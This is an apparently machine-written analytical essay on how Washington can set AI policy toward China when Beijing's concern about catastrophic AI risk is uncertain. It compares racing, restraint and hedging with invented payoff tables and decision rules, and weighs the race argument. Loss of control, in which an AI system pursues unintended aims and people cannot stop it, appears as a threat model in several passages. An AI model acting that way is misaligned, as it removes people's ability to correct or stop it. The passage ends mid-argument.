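# US AI policy when China's seriousness about catastrophic risk is uncertain

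## What does the United States not know about China and AI catastrophe?

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government considers the other when it makes AI policy. In Washington, arguments over how fast to build, what to sell to Chinese buyers and what to negotiate tend to depend on how seriously people think Beijing takes the risk of catastrophe. Some people think Chinese leaders fear an AI disaster and would give something up to prevent one. Others think Beijing raises the subject to slow the United States down or to look like the responsible power. No American official can say with confidence who is right, and quite possibly nobody in Beijing can either.

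*Catastrophic AI risk* is the risk of mass harm from advanced AI through misuse, accident, military escalation or loss of human control. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, gives the example of terrorists using AI to make a new bioweapon that evades detection or treatment. Sullivan, who was President Joe Biden's national security adviser, also worries that armed forces will use AI to speed up decisions until a system accidentally starts a war. In the longer term, he foresees a powerful system pursuing aims its makers never intended. That could lead to *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. How seriously people take this last danger depends on how far they expect AI to advance, and Sullivan describes forecasts ranging from decades of ordinary adoption to an explosion of superhuman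 ability within a few years.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general AI models at a given time, which today include the newest models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. *Compute* means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. One example is the H200, a processor that the American chip designer Nvidia can sell to China only under licence from Washington, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI). Compute comes up constantly in American policy towards China because Washington can withhold it, unlike ideas or talent.

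### Two pictures of China, and why two are too few

These arguments rely mostly on two simple pictures of China. In one, China is a *sincere risk-reducer* that would make real sacrifices to lower catastrophic AI risk if the United States did the same. In the other, it is an *instrumental rival* that talks about AI risk mainly to slow, learn from or outmanoeuvre the United States. Each picture suggests a policy (negotiating with a sincere risk-reducer or outpacing an instrumental rival), which probably explains much of its appeal.

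Both pictures conflate how worried the Chinese government is about an AI catastrophe with whether it would accept limits on its own conduct and keep to them. Knowing the answer to the first question is not enough to answer the second.

A government might sincerely believe that a runaway AI system could kill millions of people, and also that the United States will keep building such systems whatever anyone else does. It would prefer that both countries hold back, but it would rather race than hold back alone, because holding back alone would leave the danger in place and give away the lead. It would be racing out of fear, but from the outside it would look very much like the instrumental rival, because it would talk about the danger while building at full speed.

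Worry may also fail to produce restraint because dangerous AI capabilities can be useful to states. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against accidental nuclear escalation because both saw that a launch through misunderstanding would be devastating. He thinks the safety of frontier AI is the nearest equivalent. But armed forces and spy agencies want many of the dangerous things that frontier AI can do, such as finding unknown software flaws for a cyberattack or persuading people to become intelligence sources. Werbach expects neither the United States nor China to give these capabilities up. This makes the Cold War comparison weaker than it first looks, since an accidental missile launch was of no use to anybody.

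A government that isn't worried about catastrophe may still keep an agreement that suits it. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Hass and Chan discuss what President Xi Jinping might have wanted from the AI talks at his Beijing summit with Trump in May 2026. Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests that Xi wants China to lead in shaping global rules for AI. He may also want a limit on American efforts to hold Chinese AI back, and a lower chance of military miscalculation. A leader could want the first two without worrying that AI will escape human control. He could then sign an agreement to report AI accidents, for example, and honour it for as long as it brought him standing abroad or some relief from American pressure.

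Chan's account also suggests that a country's willingness to accept a binding agreement depends on what the agreement covers. He thinks the United States and China can work together against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, because both countries are targets, and that they can do so without broad trust. But he expects neither to accept binding limits on military AI. A single description of China's attitude to agreements will therefore be wrong about some of them.

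How much China worries about AI also depends on the risk. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's minister of state security published an essay on six principal risks of AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. A ruling party that fears losing its grip on public opinion has every reason to regulate chatbots strictly. Its worry about AI is real, but may have little to do with bioweapons or loss of control. Strict rules at home also don't imply a willingness to accept rules from abroad. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian article that draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a leadership that treats domestic security regulation and international rivalry as entirely separate, and that remains unwilling to accept outside limits on development. This is the outlet's interpretation,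 but it is coherent.

### A divided or changing China

Chinese officials' statements in autumn 2026 also give some reason to doubt that the government has a single view of AI risk, as people assume when they write that "Beijing wants" something. While the state security minister was warning of dangers, the foreign ministry was accusing people who called for a slowdown of fearmongering. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, which relies on Bloomberg, reports that China's cyberspace regulator issued an updated safety framework that stresses the need to watch whether the technology might outrun people's ability to control it. It also reports that executives of Chinese AI companies have generally not called for slower development as a safety measure.

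Other parts of the Chinese state have different priorities. VietnamPlus' *Ngành AI Trung Quốc vượt 180 tỷ USD* (2026) reports that an industry ministry official told a conference in Beijing in early December that more than 30 percent of large manufacturers now use AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries.

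In most countries, security ministries warn about new technology and industry ministries promote it, so the contrast in China may be only a division of labour and does not show a power struggle. It still matters to anyone negotiating with China, because diplomats may sign an agreement in good faith that the army resents and companies ignore. China would then break its promise to the United States even though its diplomats had not meant to deceive.

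The government's advisers do not agree among themselves either. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises a forum in Hong Kong at which several of them rejected a general slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount", though he would restrict systems able to rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a state-oriented research institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, along with mandatory incident reporting. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. None of these men speaks for the government, but a US official could use quotes from this one event, or even from Gao alone, to present Chinese advisers as either reckless or cautious.

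Attitudes also change. A serious accident might frighten a complacent leadership, or a nervous one might grow bolder after gaining a sudden technical lead. American signals have shifted quickly. In September 2026 Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax", as Mint reports, and in the same month he agreed with Xi to set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. By November, according to VOA, he told an audience in Shenzhen that it needed watching. A Chinese analyst would find it hard to classify the American position as either sincere or instrumental.

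### Why public statements settle so little

A statement helps distinguish two kinds of government only if one kind is more likely to make it than the other. Suppose an American official thinks China is equally likely to be sincere about reducing AI risk or to be a rival that talks about safety for strategic advantage. She expects a sincere China to give a speech on AI safety with 95 percent probability, and a rival China to give the same speech with 90 percent probability. If China gives the speech, her confidence that it is sincere should rise only from 50 percent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent. These figures are invented, but she would learn little from any speech that both kinds of government are about equally likely to give.

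It is unclear from Xi's own words whether he fears losing control of AI. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, the state-backed newspaper Global Times (2026) reported. A leader who feared loss of control would say that, but so would one who wanted to look responsible three days after Washington had tightened its chip restrictions, since the statement committed him to nothing in particular.

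Beijing could fear an AI catastrophe and still reject a slowdown, although its rejection seems to suggest indifference and many Americans will take it as proof. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for frontier AI to be paced worldwide, which he said would require cooperation with China. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. But Amodei had also argued that democracies should keep as large a lead as possible over authoritarian states, and that the United States should keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. enikos.gr's *Κίνα*, a Greek summary of reporting by the Guardian, quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, who says Beijing sees such calls as an attempt to lock in the American advantage. In The News International's *Does China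 agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Su says China views AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

The Chinese press offers some support for both readings. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Chinese experts who regard American calls to slow down and American refusals to stop as the same policy of containment. Two days earlier, the same newspaper published *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), which argues that the winner of an AI race would not escape the technology's dangers. Because the newspaper is state-backed, both articles are poor evidence of what China's leaders privately believe. The enikos.gr summary includes a more useful observation from Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia, who sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than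 people might assume. He points out that the new edition of China's safety framework covers autonomous AI agents and systems that learn to improve themselves, which are still hypothetical.

The refusal is also limited evidence simply because Washington had never offered to slow down. A sincere risk-reducer, by definition, accepts sacrifices *if the United States does the same*. The calls to slow down came from American companies, and the US government opposed them. After his September summit with Xi, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The refusal is still some evidence against Beijing's seriousness, because a government desperate to reduce the risk might have answered with its own proposal. But it does not show what China would do if the United States were willing to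 slow down too.

China's preference for the United Nations is just as hard to interpret. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo welcomes further talks with Washington but insists that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Beijing may think that a global danger should be handled in a global forum, or it may have noticed, as Werbach has, that its influence in international organisations grows when the United States disengages from them.

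### The position in early December 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States leads in frontier AI and China is close behind. In September Trump claimed a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". That is a politician's estimate, but the analysts in the Guardian's reporting agree that the United States leads and that China has narrowed the gap. Washington is tightening its controls on compute, most recently with a November rule on remote access to advanced chips, while talks with China continue. The two governments held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month their leaders agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a further exchange by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Kanchwala, following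 the South China Morning Post, describes the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reports that the two presidents were warm towards each other in Shenzhen but did not settle their dispute over chips. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit, which *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026) places in Miami on 14 and 15 December. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* lists AI among the three pillars of the summit's agenda, but under the heading of innovation, so a substantial agreement on catastrophic risk would be surprising.

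American officials will have to make most of their decisions before anyone finds out what Beijing wants, and some of those decisions could go badly wrong as a result. A promise by both countries to stop training larger models, backed only by China's word, might be very valuable if China is sincere but could be a disaster if it is not. Other decisions seem to depend far less on China's intentions. Protecting an American laboratory's models from theft, for example, is sensible whatever Xi believes about losing control of AI. Officials therefore need to know which policies require resolving the uncertainty about China first and which do acceptably well without an answer.

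## How can policies be compared when China's intentions are unknown?

An American official who can't tell whether China is a sincere risk-reducer or an instrumental rival can still compare policies by working out how well each would do in either case. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has several rules for choosing between them. The rules need different amounts of information, and the one an official uses, knowingly or not, can change which policy looks best.

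### Three policies and some invented numbers

Suppose the United States has three options. Under *all-out racing*, it builds frontier AI as fast as it can and does not negotiate. Under *restraint on trust*, it slows down and takes China's word that China is doing the same. Under the *hedge*, it keeps its lead and guards its technology while offering China mutual limits that it can drop if China cheats. The scores below are invented, and a higher score is better for the United States.

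| Policy | Score if China is a sincere risk-reducer | Score if China is an instrumental rival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-out racing | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Restraint on trust | 90 | 10 | 40 |
| Hedge | 80 | 45 | 10 |

Racing against a sincere China scores only 60 because the United States keeps its lead but misses a chance to make both countries safer. Restraint on trust does very well if China is sincere and very badly if China uses the pause to overtake. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject, says that after such a defeat authoritarian governments might shape the rules for AI, and the best models might make large-scale automated repression possible. The hedge does slightly worse than the best policy in each case. A sincere China would have accepted a faster deal with less suspicion, and a rival gains some time from the talks.

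### Dominance and expected value

One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. No policy in the table dominates any other. But if a proposal to race while leaving American models poorly guarded scored 55 and 35, all-out racing would dominate it, and an official could reject it without judging China's intentions. A *no-regret measure* is a policy that dominates doing nothing, because it leaves the United States better off whatever China intends.

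Officials can justify choosing one policy over another without estimating how likely China is to be serious about catastrophic risk if the policy is at least as good in both cases and better in one. This is the most secure argument they can have, but it rarely settles the largest questions, because a policy with big benefits in one case usually has drawbacks in the other.

To find a policy's *expected value*, one multiplies each score by the probability of that case and adds the results. Let *p* be the probability that China is sincere. Then:

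- All-out racing is worth 60*p* + 50(1 − *p*), or 50 + 10*p*.
- Restraint on trust is worth 90*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 + 80*p*.
- The hedge is worth 80*p* + 45(1 − *p*), or 45 + 35*p*.

The hedge beats racing when 45 + 35*p* is greater than 50 + 10*p*, that is, when *p* is above 20 percent. It beats restraint on trust when *p* is below about 78 percent. An official who thinks China is probably a rival (*p* = 30 percent) and a colleague who thinks it is probably sincere (*p* = 70 percent) should therefore both choose the hedge, and they don't need to settle their disagreement about China yet.

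Without the hedge, the two colleagues would have to choose opposite policies, because racing and restraint on trust have equal expected value when *p* is about 57 percent and their estimates fall on either side of that. Anyone who believes that the United States must either outpace China or trust it is in roughly the same position. The argument about China's sincerity may be more heated because people leave out the other options.

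In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, RAND researchers Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) recommend asking of any analysis that relies on assumed probabilities how much those probabilities would have to change to alter the conclusion. In the table, an official who puts *p* at 50 percent would have to move almost 30 points to abandon the hedge, but only about seven to switch between racing and restraint on trust. Information about China is worth gathering only if it might move *p* past one of these thresholds.

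### Minimax regret

Some officials will refuse to give a number for *p*. They can use regret instead, which is the best score available in a given case minus the score of the policy they chose. If China is sincere, the best available score is 90, so racing has a regret of 30. If China is a rival, racing is the best policy and has no regret. Under the statistician Leonard Savage's rule of *minimax regret*, an official picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the table, that policy is the hedge, with a largest regret of 10.

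This differs from planning for the worst. An official who looked only at each policy's lowest score would choose racing, whose lowest score is 50, over the hedge, whose lowest is 45. That choice loses 20 points if China is sincere and gains only five if it isn't. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) recommends that leaders be ready to adapt their plans to hard cases, since nobody can know the path AI will take. That is milder than the lowest-score rule its title might suggest, and it responds more to uncertainty about the technology than about Chinese motives.

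Savage had limited faith in minimax regret. Lempert and colleagues explain that he offered it as a rule of thumb for people who are both vague about probabilities and agreed that, for some strategies, even the largest loss would be acceptably small. In the preface to the revised edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) listed minimax rules among "ill-founded" statistical devices. He had come to think that careful reasoning leads people back to personal probabilities. On that view, the official who refuses to estimate *p* should try harder, even if she can only give a rough range.

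Adding an option to the list can also change which existing policy comes out best under the rule, even if nobody following the rule would choose the new option. Suppose a negotiator adds a fourth option, a sweeping treaty without inspections, which scores 125 if China is sincere and 0 if it is a rival. Its largest regret is 50, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But it raises the best available score with a sincere China from 90 to 125. The hedge now has a largest regret of 45, while restraint on trust stays at 40, so the recommended policy switches from the hedge to restraint on trust.

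### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues use the term *deep uncertainty* for situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely various outcomes are, or how much each outcome matters. American policy towards China on AI fits this description well. In such situations, they look for policies that do well enough across a wide range of plausible futures and according to the different values of the people involved. They advise against looking for the best policy, because a policy tuned to one forecast may fail badly when the forecast is wrong. They compare their approach with *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's name for accepting any option that meets a set standard.

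The standard strongly affects which policies in the table pass the test. If the United States can accept any score of at least 40, racing and the hedge both pass, and restraint on trust fails. The test does not rank the two that pass. If the standard is 55, every policy fails. An official could instead set a limit on regret, which is closer to how the RAND researchers define robustness in their calculations. With a limit of 15, only the hedge passes.

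In *robust decision making*, analysts list the available policies, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, the measures of success and the possible relationships among these. A computer then generates hundreds to millions of scenarios and searches for ones in which a promising policy does badly. The analysts revise the policy and test it again. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes this as using computation to stress-test strategies rather than to improve predictions.

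When the researchers tried the method on sustainable development in the twenty-first century, they found no robust fixed strategy, so they turned to strategies that change as evidence comes in. They also describe a related planning method that combines actions meant to influence the future, actions that limit the harm if things go badly, and "signposts", which are observations that would lead planners to change course. For China policy, an offer of mutual limits might belong to the first group and tighter security at American laboratories to the second. A signpost might be whether Beijing reports a serious AI accident that it could have hidden.

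### What cheating does to the hedge

The hedge looks very good in the table, partly because its score of 45 against a rival is based on the assumption that the rival gains little from the talks. If the rival cheated on the mutual limits for a year before anyone noticed, and this score fell to 30, the hedge's expected value would become 30 + 50*p*. It would then beat racing only when *p* is above 50 percent, and restraint on trust only when *p* is below about 67 percent. The range over which it is the best choice would shrink from 58 percentage points to 17, and an official would again need a fairly precise estimate of *p*.

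The rules also no longer give the same answer. The hedge still has the smallest maximum regret, at 20, but it no longer meets a standard of 40 in both cases, while racing does. Lempert and colleagues also use *relative regret*, which is regret divided by the best score available in that case, since a loss of $100 matters more to someone who could have made $200 than to someone who could have made a million. Racing does better by that measure, because its worst shortfall is 33 percent, with a sincere China, while the hedge's is 40 percent, against a rival.

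If the score falls below about 23, the hedge does not have the highest expected value at any *p*. An official using minimax regret would still choose it until the score fell to 20. Between 20 and about 23, she would be choosing a policy that no estimate of China's sincerity could justify, and critics of the rule object to this kind of result.

The case for the hedge depends at least as much on how quickly the United States can detect cheating and withdraw as on what China intends. That is encouraging, because American officials have much more influence over detection than over Xi's private beliefs.

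### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

China's intentions are only one of the things American officials don't know. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) proposes a way to plan for several unknowns together. Foreign Affairs published the essay in January 2026, and the website Kritik Bakis (2026) reprinted it a month later.

The essay poses three questions, each with two possible answers. Will AI progress accelerate towards *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or remain uneven and level off for a while? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy? And is China racing to the frontier, or putting its resources into using AI and imitating American advances later? The answers combine into eight possible worlds. In World One, superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing. Sullivan says in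 a PBS interview, *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026), that many people, including the heads of major American AI companies, think we live in this world.

Sullivan and Feldman think a few priorities hold across most of the worlds, although their relative importance varies. The United States needs compute and the energy to run it, advanced manufacturing and robotics, and strong basic research with the talent to do it. It also needs to manage the risks of AI, spread American systems abroad and work with allies. Other policies suit some worlds and fail in others:

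| Policy | Where it makes most sense | Where it is weaker or harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A crash programme like the Manhattan Project | Superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China races | Progress levels off, or China holds back |
| Tight chip export controls | Copying is hard and China races | China has good chips of its own, or can copy models by other means |
| Releasing or widely licensing safe versions of models | Progress levels off and copying is easy | Superintelligence is possible and copying is hard |
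| Slowing down alone | Superintelligence is possible and China isn't racing | China races, perhaps in secret |

Few people in Washington oppose most of the priorities that hold in every world. These priorities hold partly because they are so broad. "Manage the risks", for example, could describe anything from a hotline to a halt in training. The policies people fight over, such as chip controls and the pace of development, are in the table of policies that depend on the world. The matrix is therefore better at showing why people disagree than at settling the disagreement, and the essay presents showing this as one of the matrix's uses.

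In their essay, Sullivan and Feldman recommend choosing a strategy by starting with a *base case*, the world that officials think most likely, and testing each proposal against it. Officials should then look for ways to limit the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even if these seem unlikely. They should also identify which policies work in several worlds, which ones they could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case were wrong. This procedure borrows from several of the rules above. Choosing a base case is a rough use of probability, and the check for damage resembles a search for large regrets. But Sullivan and Feldman don't score the policies, so two officials could follow the procedure and reach different ones.

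Lempert and colleagues would probably also object to the table's two columns. They say of scenario planning in general that any small set of scenarios is ultimately arbitrary and provides no systematic way to compare policies, and this applies even more to a set of two. For example, neither column covers a China that fears catastrophe but races anyway.

The third question in the matrix, whether China is racing, also differs from whether China takes catastrophic risk seriously. China could fear catastrophe and race anyway. It could also hold back from the frontier for reasons other than fear, since copying American models later may be cheaper. An official who knew for certain that China was racing would therefore still not know whether Beijing would accept mutual limits.

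That gap matters most in World One, where Sullivan and Feldman want risk management with China to "move center stage" because both countries have an interest in keeping superintelligence under human control. They discuss an agreement by both countries to limit development, but call it fragile because of distrust, the difficulty of verification and the gains from breaking it. Whether it is worth trying depends on whether China shares that interest, and the matrix is more or less built on the assumption that it does. Making this a fourth question would give sixteen worlds. I suspect the answer would change little in the worlds where AI levels off and China isn't racing, since nobody would need a pact to restrain development.

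### Objections to looking for a robust policy

The payoffs are guesses, and nobody should choose a policy because a table gave it 80 points. But an official who favours racing is also guessing, perhaps without realising it, at how bad a Chinese lead would be and how much a deal could improve safety. Writing the numbers down allows a critic to change one and see how the result changes, as with the fall from 45 to 30. Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, criticises a common use of models, in which analysts estimate an unknown quantity and then choose whatever would be best if the estimate were exactly right. He argues that a way of making decisions should be judged by how it performs across all the possible states of the world.

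This reply fails if every score can vary without restriction, because any of the three policies can then rank first. Lempert and colleagues accept that a completely unrestricted set of scenarios would support no useful argument about policy. Testing for robustness therefore requires some evidence about which scores are plausible, and there is little such evidence in AI policy.

Another objection is that American policy changes Chinese behaviour, so analysts cannot treat China's type as fixed. Sullivan and Feldman concede that American decisions partly determine which world emerges. In one of their scenarios, a China that had been holding back starts racing almost overnight once the United States reaches superintelligence.

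The scores already include part of this influence. Even a sincere China would not hold back while the United States raced, which is one reason racing scores just 60. But the table leaves out the chance that American conduct makes China more or less sincere. The official can include it by giving each policy its own *p*. Suppose *p* is 50 percent under the hedge, which gives an expected value of 62.5. If restraint on trust would win over doubters in Beijing and raise *p* to 70 percent, it would be worth 66, more than the hedge. If it would instead embolden hardliners and lower *p* to 40 percent, it would be worth only 42. The calculation is still simple, but the official now has to estimate how China would react to each policy, which may be harder than estimating whether China is sincere.

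This also weakens some dominance arguments. If racing scores better than the alternatives whatever China intends, it is the right choice as long as US policy doesn't change those intentions. But racing can still be a mistake if it makes the worse case more likely.

A hedge may also be just a way to avoid choosing. American strategists like the middle ground. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, calls his approach a "Goldilocks solution", between complete containment of China and complete cooperation with it. Sullivan told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the Biden administration's plan was to "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition". Both phrases are so broad that people who disagree about every chip sale could accept them. Lempert and colleagues see the same danger in strategies that promise to adapt, because leaders can pretend to be flexible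 to put off a hard decision or leave it to a successor.

I think this objection is right about many hedges, and the table shows why. A policy halfway between racing and restraint on trust would score 75 if China is sincere and 30 if it is a rival, so it would never have a higher expected value than both of them. The hedge in the table does better only because American security measures limit what a rival can gain from the talks, and the talks recover some of the safety that racing would forfeit. Supporters of a hedge should be able to say which loss each part limits and what China would have to do for the United States to change the mixture. McFaul goes some way towards this, since he would limit Chinese acquisition of technology that threatens American security and otherwise keep trade and investment going, but the difficult part is deciding which technology that is.

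The most serious objection is that human extinction would be worse than anything on the table's scale, where scores run from 10 to 90. Suppose extinction scores −100,000. A policy that raises its probability by one in a thousand then loses 100 points, which is more than the gap between the best and worst entries in the table. The choice would then depend entirely on tiny differences in probability that nobody knows how to measure.

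Switching to another decision rule doesn't help much. Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so an outcome with one chance in a billion counts as much as a likely one. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can be too sensitive to improbable disasters and can give "clearly unreasonable results". They try to deal with this by searching for the futures and values under which a robust policy would do badly. This makes the risks explicit, but people still have to decide whether to accept them.

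The prospect of extinction does not clearly favour either restraint or racing. Supporters of restraint argue that racing makes loss of control more likely, while supporters of racing reply that slowing down might let a less careful developer build advanced AI first. If both effects are possible, the enormous negative value assigned to extinction counts against both policies, and an official has to compare two small probabilities. If a measure lowers the risk of extinction whether or not China is sincere, and its other drawbacks are modest, she can adopt it without knowing how large that value should be. But if a policy lowers the risk with a sincere China and raises it with a rival, she needs a view about China's intentions.

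## Do arguments for racing China depend on Beijing being indifferent to AI risk?

The *race argument* is that the United States must develop advanced AI as fast as it can because China will otherwise get there first. It sounds strongest when Beijing seems reckless, but much of it would still apply if Xi were terrified of losing control of AI, because a government that fears a dangerous technology can still build it and use it against its rivals.

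The argument has five premises:

1. The first country to hold sufficiently advanced AI will gain a decisive advantage over all others.
2. China will pursue such AI whatever Washington does.
3. An American lead is safer than a Chinese one, or better in some other way.
4. Moving as fast as possible secures that lead.
5. Nobody can enforce a deal under which both countries hold back.

If all five are true, racing looks like the only sensible policy. But they fare differently if China is a sincere risk-reducer.

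| Premise | If China is a sincere risk-reducer |
|---|---|
| Decisive advantage | Stands, because it is a claim about technology |
| China will pursue it regardless | Fails, because China would hold back if the United States did |
| An American lead is safer or better | Weakens as a claim about safety, stands as a claim about values and power |
| Speed secures the lead | Mostly stands, though the United States would need less speed |
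| No enforceable deal | Weakens, because China would want a deal to work but neither side could simply trust the other |

If Beijing takes catastrophic risk seriously, the claim that China will pursue advanced AI no matter what is false almost by definition. It could still be true that China will keep going as long as the United States does. That is a good reason for the United States not to stop alone, but it does little to justify refusing to find out whether both countries would stop together.

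### The case for racing

In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz credits two essays from 2024 with doing the most to spread the argument for racing. One is *Situational Awareness*, a series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even allow its holder to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them.

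Aschenbrenner writes that he "genuinely" does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, and allows that it might behave responsibly with superintelligence. But he points to its record of mass detention and surveillance, and argues that a dictator with an obedient robotic police force would never again have to fear a coup or an uprising. He would not risk American freedom on the hope that Chinese leaders would resist the temptation to use such power.

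Aschenbrenner's argument about safety also depends only partly on Chinese recklessness. He says that with a two-year lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it, for example by pausing for six months to make sure its systems were under control, but that a two-month lead would leave no time to spare. Two governments that feared disaster could still end up in such a close race, because each would also fear the other arriving first. One of his arguments does assume that China would be careless. He warns that if China stole American models and took fewer precautions, it could overtake the United States during an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems.

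He calls the idea of an international safety treaty "fanciful" because, he argues, a government that takes advanced AI seriously enough to fear it will also have noticed that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. On this view, evidence that Beijing fears loss of control is also evidence that it understands what it could gain. Trying to ease the competition by persuading Chinese leaders that superintelligence is near and dangerous could therefore backfire, since they may believe only that it is near.

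Aschenbrenner adds that countries would have too much to gain by cheating on a ban on superintelligence. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of weapons, so secretly building more would not have changed much. A ban on superintelligence would be closer to a world with no nuclear weapons, in which the first country to cheat would gain an enormous advantage. He would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept safety rules in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

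The other essay, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and, as Mateusz quotes him, share its benefits with a widening group of countries in exchange for their support. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his hope that the lead might become durable and produce an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently hold the position they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Beijing's fear of an AI accident would hardly affect this argument, because it is about who should hold power. The argument also doesn't require maximum speed. Amodei still aimed for a large democratic lead when he called for pacing frontier AI in September 2026.

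American officials tend to give shorter versions of the argument for racing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as capable people. Mateusz repeats the journalist Garrison Lovely's complaint that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI for a decisive advantage. Trump's version in September 2026 was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). His remark in Shenzhen two months later that AI needed watching does not contradict this, because a president can believe that AI is dangerous, and that Xi thinks so too, and still want to win.

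### Chinese carelessness and Chinese power

One argument for racing China is that Beijing is indifferent to AI risk and would cut corners on safety, so a Chinese project would be more likely to end in catastrophe. This argument is much weaker if Chinese leaders are as worried as American ones, although a worried government could still be incompetent.

The argument from Chinese power is that China might build superintelligence and control it perfectly, which would give an authoritarian government an obedient system for watching its own citizens and coercing other countries. If China took safety seriously, that would not remove this danger and might even increase it, because the better Beijing is at controlling AI, the more it can do with it.

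The argument from power can favor racing even without the argument from indifference, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an American official gives a safe American victory a value of 100, a catastrophe 0, and a safe Chinese victory some value *v* between 0 and 100. If the United States races, it has an 80 percent chance of finishing first, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If it takes more care, those chances fall to 50 percent and 5 percent. Racing is then worth 0.85 × (80 + 0.2*v*), and taking care is worth 0.95 × (50 + 0.5*v*). Racing is better if *v* is below about 67.

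Now suppose the official learns that China is sincere and lowers her estimate of the risk under the careful policy from 5 percent to 1 percent. Racing is still better if *v* is below about 57, so learning that Beijing is serious about risk changes the answer only if *v* is between about 57 and 67. Someone who values a world under Chinese dominance at 30 should race in both cases, and someone who values it at 80 should not race in either. The example shows the argument from power at its strongest because it leaves out any chance of a deal, which is the main thing that Chinese sincerity would make possible.

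Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example in which the chance of a deal matters more than whether Beijing is indifferent to the risk. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as disastrous as losing control of its own, whether or not China controls the system. A government that cares about its own survival will go ahead, knowing that it is risking human extinction. But if an agreement could push the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent, the same government would hold back. To decide, it has to judge what China would do under an agreement, but it can race without thinking that either country is indifferent.

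### Does the race argument defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman agree with advocates of racing that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that these assumptions are also reasons not to race, and consider the dangers an American project would have to survive.

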